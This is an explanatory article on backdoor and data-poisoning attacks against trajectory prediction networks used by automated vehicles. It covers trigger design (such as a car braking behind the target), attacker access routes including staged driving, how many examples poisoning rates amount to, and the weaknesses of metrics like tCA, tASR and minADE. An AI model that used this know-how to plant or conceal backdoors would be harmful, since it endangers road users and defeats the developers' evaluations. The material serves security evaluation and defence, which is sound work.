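# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on trajectory prediction models

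## What a trajectory predictor does and what a planted trigger changes

Trajectory prediction models forecast where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts because it has to choose its path before the cars around it have moved. Modern predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic, so anyone who can alter the recordings can alter what the network learns. In a backdoor attack, someone changes part of the training data so that the trained predictor behaves normally in ordinary traffic but gives a forecast chosen by the attacker whenever another vehicle makes a particular movement, called the trigger. That forecast is called the trigger-activated response.

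### From tracks to forecasts

Conventional driving software runs as a chain. Perception software finds the surrounding road users in camera and lidar data and tracks each one from frame to frame. The predictor extends those tracks into the future, a planner picks a path for the automated vehicle, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary inputs to motion planning. A wrong forecast can therefore change the chosen path even when the sensors and tracker work perfectly.

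The predictor's input is small compared with video. It consists of a lane map and about two seconds of past positions for each nearby road user, given as x and y coordinates seen from above. Early models drew the map and the tracks as an image, while later ones represent each lane as a series of connected points. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later approach gives good accuracy with fewer parameters. Benchmarks usually score the forecast for one road user per scene, called the target vehicle.

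Many trajectory predictors output five or ten possible paths, typically three to six seconds long, and attach a probability to each. They predict several because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and no driver would follow the average of those two paths.

Trajectory prediction needs no manual labeling because the recording shows what the target vehicle did next. The correct answer for a training scene is the rest of that vehicle's track. This makes training data inexpensive to produce, but it also means an attacker can replace the rest of the track and the model will learn from the replacement as if it were correct.

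### How one vehicle's movement changes another's forecast

A trigger performed by one car can alter the forecast for another because the network mixes information between them. One such network is AutoBot, introduced in *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction* (Girgis, Golemo and colleagues, 2021) and used in one of the main backdoor studies.

AutoBot turns each vehicle's position at each time step into a vector of numbers. It then applies attention, which updates one vector with a weighted sum of others, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match under a learned comparison. Attention first runs along time for each vehicle separately, so a car's latest vector reflects, for example, that it has been slowing down. It then runs across vehicles within each time step, which updates the target's vector with a weighted sum of the other vehicles'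 vectors. The encoder repeats these two steps several times. A decoder then starts from one set of learned "seed" numbers per candidate future, combines it with the map and the encoded history, and produces all the time steps of that future at once.

The network can give weight to vehicles that could not plausibly influence the target. Drivers react mostly to what is in front of them, but the network has no such rule and learns only from correlations in its training data. If a car braking behind the target appears often enough with a particular future trajectory, training can strengthen the weights that link the two. AutoBot also treats the vehicles as an unordered set, so the attacker's car can appear anywhere in the input list.

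### Measuring forecast error

Two distances dominate the field. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and real positions over all future time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. With $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast position at step $t$, $y_t$ for the real one, and $T$ steps in total:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert$$

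Suppose a target vehicle drives straight at 10 m/s, so that after one, two and three seconds it is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), in metres. A predictor offers three futures:

| Forecast | Positions at 1, 2 and 3 s | Distances from the truth (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drives a little slower | (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B: surges ahead, then eases off | (13, 0), (23, 0), (32, 0) | 3, 3, 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
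| C: moves into the next lane | (10, 1), (20, 4), (27, 4) | 1, 4, 5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The usual summary is minADE_k, the lowest ADE among the k most likely forecasts. Here minADE_3 is 2.0 m, from forecast A. If the predictor ranks A as most likely, minADE_1 is also 2.0 m. *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) instead defines minADE_k as the ADE of the forecast with the lowest FDE. That definition selects B and gives 2.7 m for the same three forecasts, so comparing two reported figures requires knowing which definition each one uses.

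If the predictor now ranks C as most likely, followed by A and B, minADE_1 rises to 3.3 m but minADE_3 stays at 2.0 m, even though a planner that gives most weight to the most likely future would now expect a lane change. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) describes a related blind spot, in which an attack that changes only forecasts other than the best one leaves the error on clean data unchanged. The paper leaves detailed study of this effect to later work.

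Clean models also make large errors, so one bad forecast is not evidence of tampering. On the nuScenes benchmark, which uses six-second forecasts, Girgis and colleagues report a minADE_10 of 1.05 m for AutoBot, but its single most likely forecast ended 8.66 m from the true position on average. Backdoor evaluations therefore need a comparison with a clean model, and some count the scenes in which the two models' forecasts differ by more than a set distance (tCA and tASR).

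### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and a response in a model that otherwise behaves normally. To plant one by poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to the past tracks in a share of the training scenes and typically replaces the target vehicle's recorded future with the desired response. The victim then trains the model as usual. The attack succeeds only if the model produces the response when the trigger appears and keeps a low clean error, meaning that its forecasts stay accurate on scenes without the trigger.

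An attacker can define a classifier's wrong output as a wrong class, but a trajectory predictor has no classes, so the attacker has to define the response geometrically. For example, in *IMPOSITION*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) describe a false lane change as a shifted final position together with a sideways deviation from the current route.

For example, an automated vehicle might be in the right lane of a road with two lanes in the same direction, with the target vehicle slightly ahead in the left lane and the attacker driving behind the target. All three travel at 10 m/s until the attacker brakes evenly to a halt over two seconds. Sampled every half second, a car at steady speed advances 5 m per step, while the attacker's car advances 4.4, 3.1, 1.9 and 0.6 m. In the data, the trigger consists only of these four shrinking distances and the car's position behind the target.

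The tracker records the trigger vehicle's braking correctly. Inside the predictor, attention over time encodes the braking, and attention between vehicles passes it into the target's vector. The poisoned weights then switch the target's forecast from going straight to moving into the right lane. The planner brakes hard to make room for a car that appears to be cutting in, but the target vehicle goes straight on, and its driver may never have noticed anything. A log of the event would contain accurate tracks and one bad forecast.

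Messaoud and colleagues use a similar scene to introduce the threat. Their experiments support its middle part, since a car braking behind the target did change AutoBot's forecasts after poisoning, though they trained the model to forecast braking or a right-hand curve. They measured the forecasts and did not run a planner, so the hard braking at the end of the scene is an inference. It is reasonable, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues mention the same danger on highways, but how much the vehicle's path changes would depend on how its planner weighs unlikely or sudden forecasts.

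### Other attacks that look similar

An attacker can also fool a predictor that nobody has poisoned. Evasion attacks do this at test time by searching for a change to the input that makes the model fail. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes methods that use the model's gradients to adjust a vehicle's past track to maximize the forecasting error. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents a version that needs no access to the model's internals. Attackers can also alter the input physically. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) covers an experiment in which objects placed near a parked vehicle distorted the history that the predictor used to forecast the vehicle's motion.

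A test-time attacker exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, which may well remain after retraining on verified data. A backdoor attacker chooses the weakness in advance, and the same retraining would remove it. Because the trigger can be nearly arbitrary, a tester who searches for the smallest harmful change to the target's own track is unlikely to find a trigger such as "a car behind brakes to a stop".

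An attacker can also poison training data to make the model worse everywhere. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and lists it separately from backdoor poisoning. The damage shows up in the clean error, provided that the validation data are themselves clean. A well-made backdoor leaves the clean error almost unchanged, so good benchmark results are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

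Some poison is also hard to spot in the training data. In the lane-change scene, the poisoned examples would show cars whose recorded futures swerve for no visible reason, and a careful reviewer might notice one. Clean-label poison is meant to pass that review. For classifiers, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as poison that alters the input and keeps the original label, so a doctored photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog". Trajectories have no such label, so the nearest equivalent is an altered scene whose recorded future still looks correct, meaning that it continues smoothly from the past, a car could drive it, and it fits the lanes. How correct a future looks is a matter of degree, because real drivers also change lanes for reasons no recording shows. Messaoud and colleagues overwrite the target's future, which is not clean-label. Pourkeshavarz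 and colleagues, in the later version of their attack, go further and use the road layout to disguise the poison.

### The two main datasets

Nearly all direct evidence on trajectory backdoors comes from models trained on nuScenes or Argoverse. Both are public collections of urban driving.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in | Boston and Singapore | Pittsburgh and Miami |
| Training examples | 32,186 | 205,942 |
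| Validation / test examples | 8,560 / 9,041 | 39,472 / 78,143 |
| Past shown to the model | up to 2 s | 2 s |
| Future to forecast | 6 s | 3 s |
| Positions per second | 2 | 10 |

The nuScenes examples come from 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released the recordings in *nuScenes* with 3D boxes around the road users. A nuScenes "scene" is one of these recordings. Poisoning studies count prediction examples rather than scenes, and one scene yields many examples.

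Chang and colleagues built the Argoverse forecasting set by automatically tracking objects through 1,006 hours of driving and keeping five-second sequences in which a vehicle was at an intersection, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic. The set is too large to check in full, and they acknowledge some error in the tracks.

These choices affect what a backdoor test can show. Most nuScenes paths are straight, as Messaoud and colleagues note, so a curved or braking response stands out more there than a turn would in Argoverse, which selects for turns. A two-second maneuver is about four points in nuScenes and twenty in Argoverse, so a trigger that depends on fine timing may be present in Argoverse but lost in nuScenes. Errors over three seconds also can't be compared with errors over six. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge provides one second of past motion and requires predictions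 for the next eight, so only half of a two-second braking trigger would fit in the input.

### From image patches to driving maneuvers

Backdoor attacks on driving models grew out of work on image recognition. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, on backdoors that enter machine-learning models through their supply chain. Many image studies followed, often using a small patch as the trigger. In June 2023 Pourkeshavarz and colleagues applied the attack to trajectory predictors, using the combined behavior of surrounding cars as the trigger instead of a patch. Messaoud and colleagues compared several hand-designed triggers in December 2023, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues published a reworked version of their attack at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024. Most direct evidence about the problem still comes from these two groups.

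Later work studies backdoors in related kinds of model. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses coordinated driving by several vehicles to trigger backdoors in end-to-end policies, networks that control the car without a separate predictor. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition, run with the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to recover triggers hidden in time-series forecasters. The organizers had planted each trigger by poisoning one thirtieth of the data. The attack most similar to those on trajectory predictors may be *BadDreamer* (2026), which targets world models, which generate a video of what will happen next on the road. Its poisoned clips show a delivery rider in the past frames and an empty road in the future ones, and a model trained on them learns to forecast a clear road when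 such a rider is in plain view.

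## Deciding who could poison the data and how much of it

A backdoor attack on a trajectory predictor requires someone to get poisoned examples into the training set and someone to later drive the trigger pattern near a vehicle running the trained model. A tester should decide who could plausibly do each before choosing any triggers, because the attacker's route into the data limits what the poisoned examples can contain. An attacker who can edit files can give the target vehicle any future trajectory, while one who can only drive in front of the recording car is limited to trajectories that some car actually drove.

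### Annotators and copied datasets

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* assumes that the attacker belongs to an outside company that labels driving data. This attacker has the whole training set but knows nothing about the training algorithm. The paper defends the assumption as realistic because outsourcing labeling is common. The public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit their labels to the company Scale AI, and the makers of BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, used the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

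Outsiders do handle the data, but what they could do to it depends on what they label. In nuScenes, a track is a sequence of labeled 3D boxes, so a dishonest annotator could move a vehicle's future positions as easily as its past ones. A poisoned example with a braking trigger would need about 16 false positions, four for the trigger vehicle's two seconds of past and twelve for the target's six seconds of future. The false boxes would no longer match the lidar points, and a careful reviewer could notice the mismatch.

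The paper's argument doesn't apply to every dataset. Software produced the tracks in the Argoverse forecasting set, so an attacker would need access to the tracking program or the finished files. The argument also fits trajectory predictors better than the driving policies it was made for. To poison a policy, the attacker changes the recorded vehicle's actions and the rewards as well, which someone drawing boxes would not normally touch. For a predictor, the boxes contain the future positions that the model learns to predict.

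Editing a finished dataset is even simpler. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume an attacker who contaminates a dataset and distributes it to a victim, who trains a model from scratch. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure. The 2024 version of their attack kept most of its effect even when the attacker had only half of the training data. Someone who shares a converted copy of a public dataset would fit their description of the attacker well, and could change the past and future trajectories in each example separately.

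An annotator has less freedom than an attacker who distributes a poisoned copy of the dataset. Examples cut from one recording can overlap in time, so a box in one example's future may also be in a later example's past, and moving it changes both. Messaoud and colleagues add triggers and responses to a chosen share of examples. An attacker who edits the file can do this exactly, but an annotator who moves boxes can do it only roughly. However, a developer can easily avoid a poisoned copy by downloading the data from the original publisher or comparing the copy with the original. Neither precaution helps if the annotator poisoned the original.

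### Drivers in front of the recording car

An attacker might also poison the data without editing any files, by staging the poisoned behavior on the road. Messaoud and colleagues come closest to this idea when they remark that attackers could record their own driving as both trigger and response. None of the trajectory studies, including theirs, tested it.

The staged route would differ from the others because the driver changes only the behavior that gets recorded. Suppose two accomplices drive near a data-collecting car. The one behind brakes hard, and the one in front changes lanes for no reason. The lane change really happened and was recorded accurately, so the boxes match the lidar and the future trajectory is physically possible. This is clean-label poison in a strong sense, since nobody has falsified anything. An attacker with only one car has to make it the target vehicle and perform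 both the trigger and the response, because no stranger will change lanes on cue.

### Vehicles that contribute model updates

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the weight changes to a server, which combines them into one shared model. A compromised vehicle can falsify its recordings, including the future trajectories, or skip the data and compute a harmful weight change directly. The server can't inspect the recordings because it never receives them. The attacker's influence depends on how many vehicles they control and how heavily the server counts each one's changes, rather than on the usual poisoning rate.

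In the poster *FedWM-Guard*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) describe this threat for world models, whose forecasts a planner uses to choose a path. Their attacker wants an obstacle to disappear, shift or slow down a few steps into the forecast when a certain route or motion pattern appears. Short-range predictions stay accurate, so the model passes ordinary validation.

Their proposed defense judges each update by the forecasts it produces. The server applies the update to a copy of the model and runs the copy on hidden test scenes. It then combines four measurements into a score:

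- the error on short-range predictions
- the distance between longer forecasts and those of a trusted reference
- violations of safety margins
- the disagreement within a group of models

The server rejects updates that score too badly and gives the rest less weight the worse they score. It then repeats the test on the combined model, because several compromised vehicles could split one harmful change into pieces that each seem harmless alone. On the road, vehicles compare old forecasts with what their sensors later recorded, and a separate controller restricts the planner if the two keep differing.

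Liu and Papadimitratos have published this design and a plan to test it in the CARLA driving simulator, but no results yet. The hidden scenes look like the weak point, because the server would notice a backdoor only if one of them contained something close to the trigger. The server can add scenes modeled on later alarms, but by then some vehicle has already encountered the trigger. Scoring updates one by one also conflicts with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides individual updates from the server, and the poster does not resolve this conflict.

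### How many examples a poisoning rate means

Percentages make the attacker's job look smaller than it is. For the two main datasets, they translate into these numbers of altered training examples:

| Dataset | Training examples | 1% | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,186 | 322 | 1,609 | 9,656 |
| Argoverse | 205,942 | 2,059 | 10,297 | 61,783 |

Someone with write access to the files could alter any of these numbers of examples with a script. For an annotator, altering 5% of nuScenes would be a lot of work but not an unreasonable amount. The dataset has about 50 prediction examples per recording, so 1,609 examples would come from roughly 30 of its 1,000 recordings. Whether one worker handles that many depends on how the labeling company divides the work. A manager, or an intruder in the company's systems, could reach all of them.

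Staged driving is much harder to scale. In nuScenes, 1,609 separate eight-second maneuvers would take 3.6 hours, and the whole dataset is 5.6 hours long. One maneuver might yield two or three overlapping examples, which would reduce the driving needed, but the same few cars would still appear in a large part of the dataset.

Argoverse is more exposed because it keeps mainly the eventful moments from 1,006 hours of driving. Selection usually favors a staged lane change over ordinary straight driving, so it raises the planted share. The three parts of the dataset hold 323,557 five-second sequences, and staging 5% of them would take about 22 hours of maneuvers, just over 2% of the driving. This assumes that every staged sequence is selected and that the attacker can find the recording cars day after day. Even so, a developer who searches fleet recordings for rare or interactive scenes should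 measure the poisoned share after the search, since the share in the raw driving may be much lower.

These calculations start from 5% because the published tests do. Messaoud and colleagues tried rates from 5% to 30%, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues from 5% to 50%. Both groups' attacks worked at 5%, at least with their better triggers. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, a later study with a title very similar to Messaoud's, adds the Argoverse 2 dataset and a second predictor, Wayformer. Its low poisoning rate is again 5%. No published study has tested a trajectory predictor below that rate.

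Studies of related models suggest that attacks could work below 5%, the lowest rate tested. The space-agency competition on time-series forecasters poisoned about 3.3% of its data. *BadDreamer* poisoned 2.5% and 5% of 28,130 nuScenes records, or about 700 and 1,400, and its attack on a video world model was weaker at the lower rate. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) goes down to 1% for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, but part of its method changes how the model learns from poisoned and clean examples, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. For language models, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

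If trajectory predictors behaved the same way, a company with millions of private examples would be no safer than a user of nuScenes, and the percentage of poisoned data would be the wrong thing to report. Nobody has checked whether they do. A tester could hold the number of poisoned examples fixed, say at 1,600, and train on progressively larger clean sets. If the backdoor still works as the clean sets grow, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage.

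### What practitioners report about access

Outside access to training data looks much rarer in industry than in the attack literature. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. A backdoor attacker normally needs access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders had both. Of the 32 published backdoor attacks that the researchers compared with the survey answers, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, the least common range in practice. By this standard, a test that poisons 30% of a trajectory model's training data mostly shows that the model can learn a trigger, and is weak evidence of what an outsider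 could achieve.

The survey applies only loosely to driving data, however. Only 9.2% of the respondents, about 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers. The questions separated people within a company, including its clients, from third parties or the general public, so it is unclear which group includes contracted annotators. A driver could also poison the data by staging maneuvers, without any access to the company.

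A closed training set can also contain open data. Among respondents who kept theirs closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from them. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing 5% of the data could apply in 40.6% of cases. This is probably an upper bound, because an attacker can't necessarily alter a public source, and the researchers did not know what checks companies run on such data. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else. An attacker who supplies the model can plant the backdoor before the developer's own data is used, so a test that starts from the developer's training set would miss it.

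Companies may worry about poisoning more than this access warrants. Messaoud and colleagues cite a 2020 industry study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues as evidence that companies consider attacks through training data the most relevant kind. For vehicles, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers and calls for more realistic evaluations and more study of training-time attacks.

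### Driving the trigger

The 4.7% figure is too strict for automated vehicles in one respect. A company can close its model to outside queries, but a car on a public road takes its input from whoever drives nearby. The attacker described by Messaoud and colleagues uses this access by performing the trigger maneuver close to the victim, so the maneuver must be one that a car can perform without endangering its driver.

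A nearby attacker also has to time the maneuver to fall within the short history that the predictor uses, about two seconds in the main datasets, while a target vehicle is in the right place. Triggers that involve several cars are harder to stage. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks*, one example requires two cars to overtake the automated vehicle simultaneously, one on each side. The attacker also has to find a vehicle that runs the poisoned model, perhaps long after planting the poison, without knowing whether the developer used the data or whether the backdoor survived training. To test the backdoor, the attacker has to drive in view of the vehicle's cameras.

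An attacker who doesn't care which vehicle reacts could choose a trigger that occurs in ordinary traffic, and would then have no need to drive near the victim. For example, a poisoned car would eventually encounter a yellow-helmeted delivery rider, the trigger in *BadDreamer*, without the attacker arranging it. A threat assessment should therefore include people who have access to the data but never intend to drive near the victim. A common trigger is harder to keep secret, however, because it may also appear in the developer's own test drives.

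There is no known case of anyone poisoning the trajectory predictor of a vehicle on the road, but this is weak evidence of safety. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) notes that few real-world reports of AI security incidents exist, and that the published ones omit crucial information about the company and its AI application. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) adds that organizations lack the guidance they need to describe such incidents. A triggered backdoor would be especially easy to mistake for an ordinary forecasting error.

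## Measuring whether a poisoned predictor obeys its trigger

Since clean predictors also make large errors, an evaluator needs to compare the suspect model with an unpoisoned one, meaning a model of the same architecture trained on data the evaluator trusts, and to measure:

- the clean error of both models
- the suspect model's distance to the trigger-activated response, on scenes with the trigger
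- the suspect model's distance to what the target vehicle really did in those scenes
- the unpoisoned model's two distances on the same triggered scenes, as a control

### What goes wrong when one is missing

Measuring how much poisoning increases a model's error on clean data requires the unpoisoned model's error on the same data. A company that trains only on the poisoned data can compare its model's clean error only with published scores.

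The distance between the forecast and the attacker's intended response is the most direct evidence of whether an attack worked. For networks that output numbers instead of classes, *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) calls this distance the attack error and treats it as the counterpart of a classifier's attack success rate. Averaging it over the whole forecast can obscure the result when the response covers only part of the forecast. For example, a lane change that starts four seconds into a six-second nuScenes forecast affects only the last four of twelve positions. For time-series forecasters, *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one error for the attacked stretch of the forecast and another for the part that should stay accurate. The same split would work for trajectories.

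A small distance between the forecast and the attacker's intended response does not always show that the trigger worked. If the attacker wants a braking forecast and the target really does brake, an accurate forecast is also close to that response. Measuring the forecast's distance to the real future identifies these cases, because that distance is also small.

That distance can overstate an attack's success. Evaluators usually add the trigger to a recorded scene, but the target's recorded path comes from a drive without it. This matters little when the added car brakes behind the target. When it brakes in front, a real driver would have slowed down too, so a good forecast departs from the recording and looks like a successful attack. An unpoisoned model's forecast departs in the same way, so comparing the two models shows how much the poison added.

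The control matters even more when an optimizer designed the trigger. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023; published at CVPR 2024) perturbs a car's past track to increase a surrogate model's error. Test-time attacks do the same, so the perturbed track might also fool a predictor that nobody poisoned. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues, using image classifiers, that a high success rate doesn't show that an input used the backdoor, because the input may exploit an unrelated weakness. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) checks for this by measuring the success rate of the same triggered images on the clean classifier.

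In Messaoud and colleagues' tests, the most likely forecast of an unpoisoned AutoBot was about 8.4 m from the braking response that their poisoning teaches, judging by the gap they report. The closest of its five forecasts was 3.3 m away. An evaluator who scored only the closest forecast, and had no unpoisoned model to compare against, might therefore report a backdoor in a clean model.

### tCA and tASR

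Classifier studies count right and wrong answers, but a forecast position is never exactly right. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues get around this by counting scenes in which the poisoned model does noticeably worse than the unpoisoned one. Let $p_i$ be the poisoned model's error on scene $i$, either ADE or FDE, and $u_i$ the unpoisoned model's error on the same scene. Then

$$\text{tCA} = \text{share of clean scenes with } p_i - u_i < 0.5\text{ m}$$

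$$\text{tASR} = \text{share of triggered scenes with } p_i - u_i > 1\text{ m}$$

The 1 m threshold comes from road geometry. Urban lanes are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane has $(3.7 - 1.7)/2 = 1$ m of space on each side. A larger sideways error puts part of the car outside the lane. The 0.5 m threshold is stricter because tCA is meant to detect damage that the victim might notice.

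The geometry justifies a 1 m margin for sideways error, but ADE and FDE count error in every direction. At 10 m/s, 1 m along the lane is a tenth of a second of driving, which rarely matters. *LMR* (Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to straight-line distances in general and proposes a metric based on lane distance. The margin also depends on the road. Messaoud and colleagues assume lanes at least 2.8 m wide and cars 1.77 m wide, which can leave only about half a meter on each side.

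Here are five invented scenes in which the target really drives straight on. The numbers are FDE in meters.

| Scene | No trigger: unpoisoned | No trigger: poisoned | Growth | Trigger: unpoisoned | Trigger: poisoned | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
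| 5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Without the trigger, the error grows by less than 0.5 m in all five scenes except scene 3, so tCA is 80%. With the trigger, it grows by more than 1 m in scenes 1, 2 and 4, so tASR is 60%.

Neither metric measures how far the error grows past the threshold. In one of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' experiments on Argoverse, poisoning raised the clean ADE of the predictor MMTransformer from 0.70 m to 1.56 m, yet tCA was still 80.37%. These figures imply that the error in the remaining fifth of the scenes grew by at least 2.3 m on average.

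### Disruption is weaker evidence than obedience

tASR counts any growth in error above 1 m, whatever the new forecast looks like. Suppose the attacker in the invented scenes wants the target's forecast to end one lane to the right, 3.7 m from where the car really went. The distances to that response, again in meters and with the trigger present, might be:

| Scene | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
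|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In scene 4 the poisoned model forecasts that the target will stay in its lane and fall 4.5 m short. tASR counts this as a success, although the attacker wanted a lane change. In scene 5 the forecast matches the response, but so does the unpoisoned model's, so the match can't be attributed to the poisoning. Counting forecasts within 1 m of the response as successes also gives 60%, but includes scene 5 instead of scene 4. Only scenes 1 and 2 show the backdoor working as the attacker intended.

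Errors can also cancel out. If the unpoisoned forecast ends 1.9 m to the left of the real position and the poisoned one 1.9 m to the right, the forecasts end 3.8 m apart, but tASR shows no change.

If an attacker only wants the automated vehicle to brake or swerve, disrupting the forecast may be enough, and tASR is then a fair measure. But tASR doesn't show that the attacker can choose which wrong forecast the model makes.

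### Does the 1 m threshold matter?

The supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* varies both thresholds:

| tCA threshold | tCA | tASR threshold | tASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 96.04% | 1 m | 95.30% |
| 0.50 m | 91.11% | 1.5 m | 93.66% |
| 0.25 m | 84.51% | 2 m | 89.18% |

Success stays near 89% even when the error has to grow by 2 m. However, these numbers conflict with the main paper, which reports a tCA of 95.30% and a tASR of 91.11% for the attack on the predictor HiVT at the standard thresholds. Two other tables in the supplement match the main paper, but the threshold table and a table on the effect of noisy inputs swap the two values.

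Swapped columns probably don't explain the error, because swapping them back would make success at 1 m 96.04%, which matches no other table. Each column also changes as expected for its label, with tCA falling as its threshold tightens and tASR falling as its threshold rises. The published numbers aren't enough to locate the error. If 91.11% is the right starting point and the loss is the same six points, success at 2 m would be closer to 85%. Either way, most successes would still count at 2 m, which is plausible because HiVT's average prediction error was 3.67 m on triggered scenes, compared with 0.66 m for the unpoisoned model on ordinary ones.

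The main paper contains another slip. For all four predictors, its success rates for two, three and four attacking vehicles match, to two decimals, its success rates for poisoning 10%, 20% and 50% of the data. One set is almost certainly a copy of the other.

### When only the best forecast counts

minADE_k ignores every forecast except the closest, and the problem grows with k. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that a model can reach deceptively low errors just by producing many samples.

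A common training method called winner-takes-all could make this worse, because it corrects only the forecast closest to the recorded future (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). In a poisoned scene the recorded future is the attacker's response, so training may make one of the six forecasts follow that response and leave the other five unchanged. minADE_6 would then hardly change when the trigger appears. Nobody has shown this happening in a poisoned predictor. Messaoud and colleagues plotted two triggered scenes from models trained with 30% poison, and all the forecasts moved toward the response in both.

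Scoring only the best of k forecasts understates the distance to the real future, because the bad forecasts are ignored. It also overstates obedience to the trigger, because one forecast near the response is enough, as the unpoisoned AutoBot's 3.3 m shows. HiVT's clean ADE of 0.66 m is its standard best-of-six score, so tASR probably uses best-of-six errors too. In that case, each success means that all six forecasts had errors more than 1 m larger than that of the unpoisoned model's best forecast. This is strong evidence of disruption, but tASR would miss a backdoor that changed only the most likely forecast.

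One alternative is miss rate, the share of target vehicles for which none of the k forecasts ends inside a window around the real final position. Argoverse 2 uses a circle with a radius of 2 m. Waymo sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and halves both for vehicles moving slower than 1.4 m/s. In a 2024 version of their study, Messaoud and colleagues propose miss rate as the formal goal of an attack because ADE and FDE have no threshold separating success from failure, but they report no miss rates.

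Miss rate does make that distinction, and Waymo's version separates a harmless error along the lane from a dangerous one across it. But it is still a best-of-k measure, so one good forecast out of six prevents a miss. Unlike tASR, it also has no built-in comparison with an unpoisoned model. Waymo's mAP is more sensitive to bad forecasts. It ranks forecasts by confidence and counts each one outside the window as a false positive, so a confident false lane change lowers the score. But a low mAP is weak evidence of poisoning by itself. Knoche and colleagues found that a leading unpoisoned predictor, trained with a distance-based loss, scored extremely poorly on a variant of mAP.

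An evaluator who knows the intended response can measure obedience more directly by placing the window around that response and checking whether the most likely forecast ends inside it. Adding up the probabilities of all forecasts that end inside the window would also reveal a backdoor that affects only one forecast.

### Scoring a defense

A defense can look effective because it damaged the model. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, tested thirteen backdoor defenses on time-series forecasters and call such results "false wins". For example, a method that filters suspicious training samples raised the distance to the attacker's pattern by 8%, which looks like progress, but it also raised the clean error by 9%. Their score sets one change against the other. With $P_0$ and $C_0$ for the attack error and clean error before the defense, and $P$ and $C$ for the same errors afterwards:

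$$\text{FDER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\tfrac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\left(0,\,1-\tfrac{C_0}{C}\right) + 1\right]$$

A score of 0.5 means no net gain, and the filtering method scored 0.499. The formula isn't enough for trajectories, because any forecast far from the response scores well, even a nonsensical one. On triggered scenes, the defended model's forecasts should also be as close to the real future as the unpoisoned model's.

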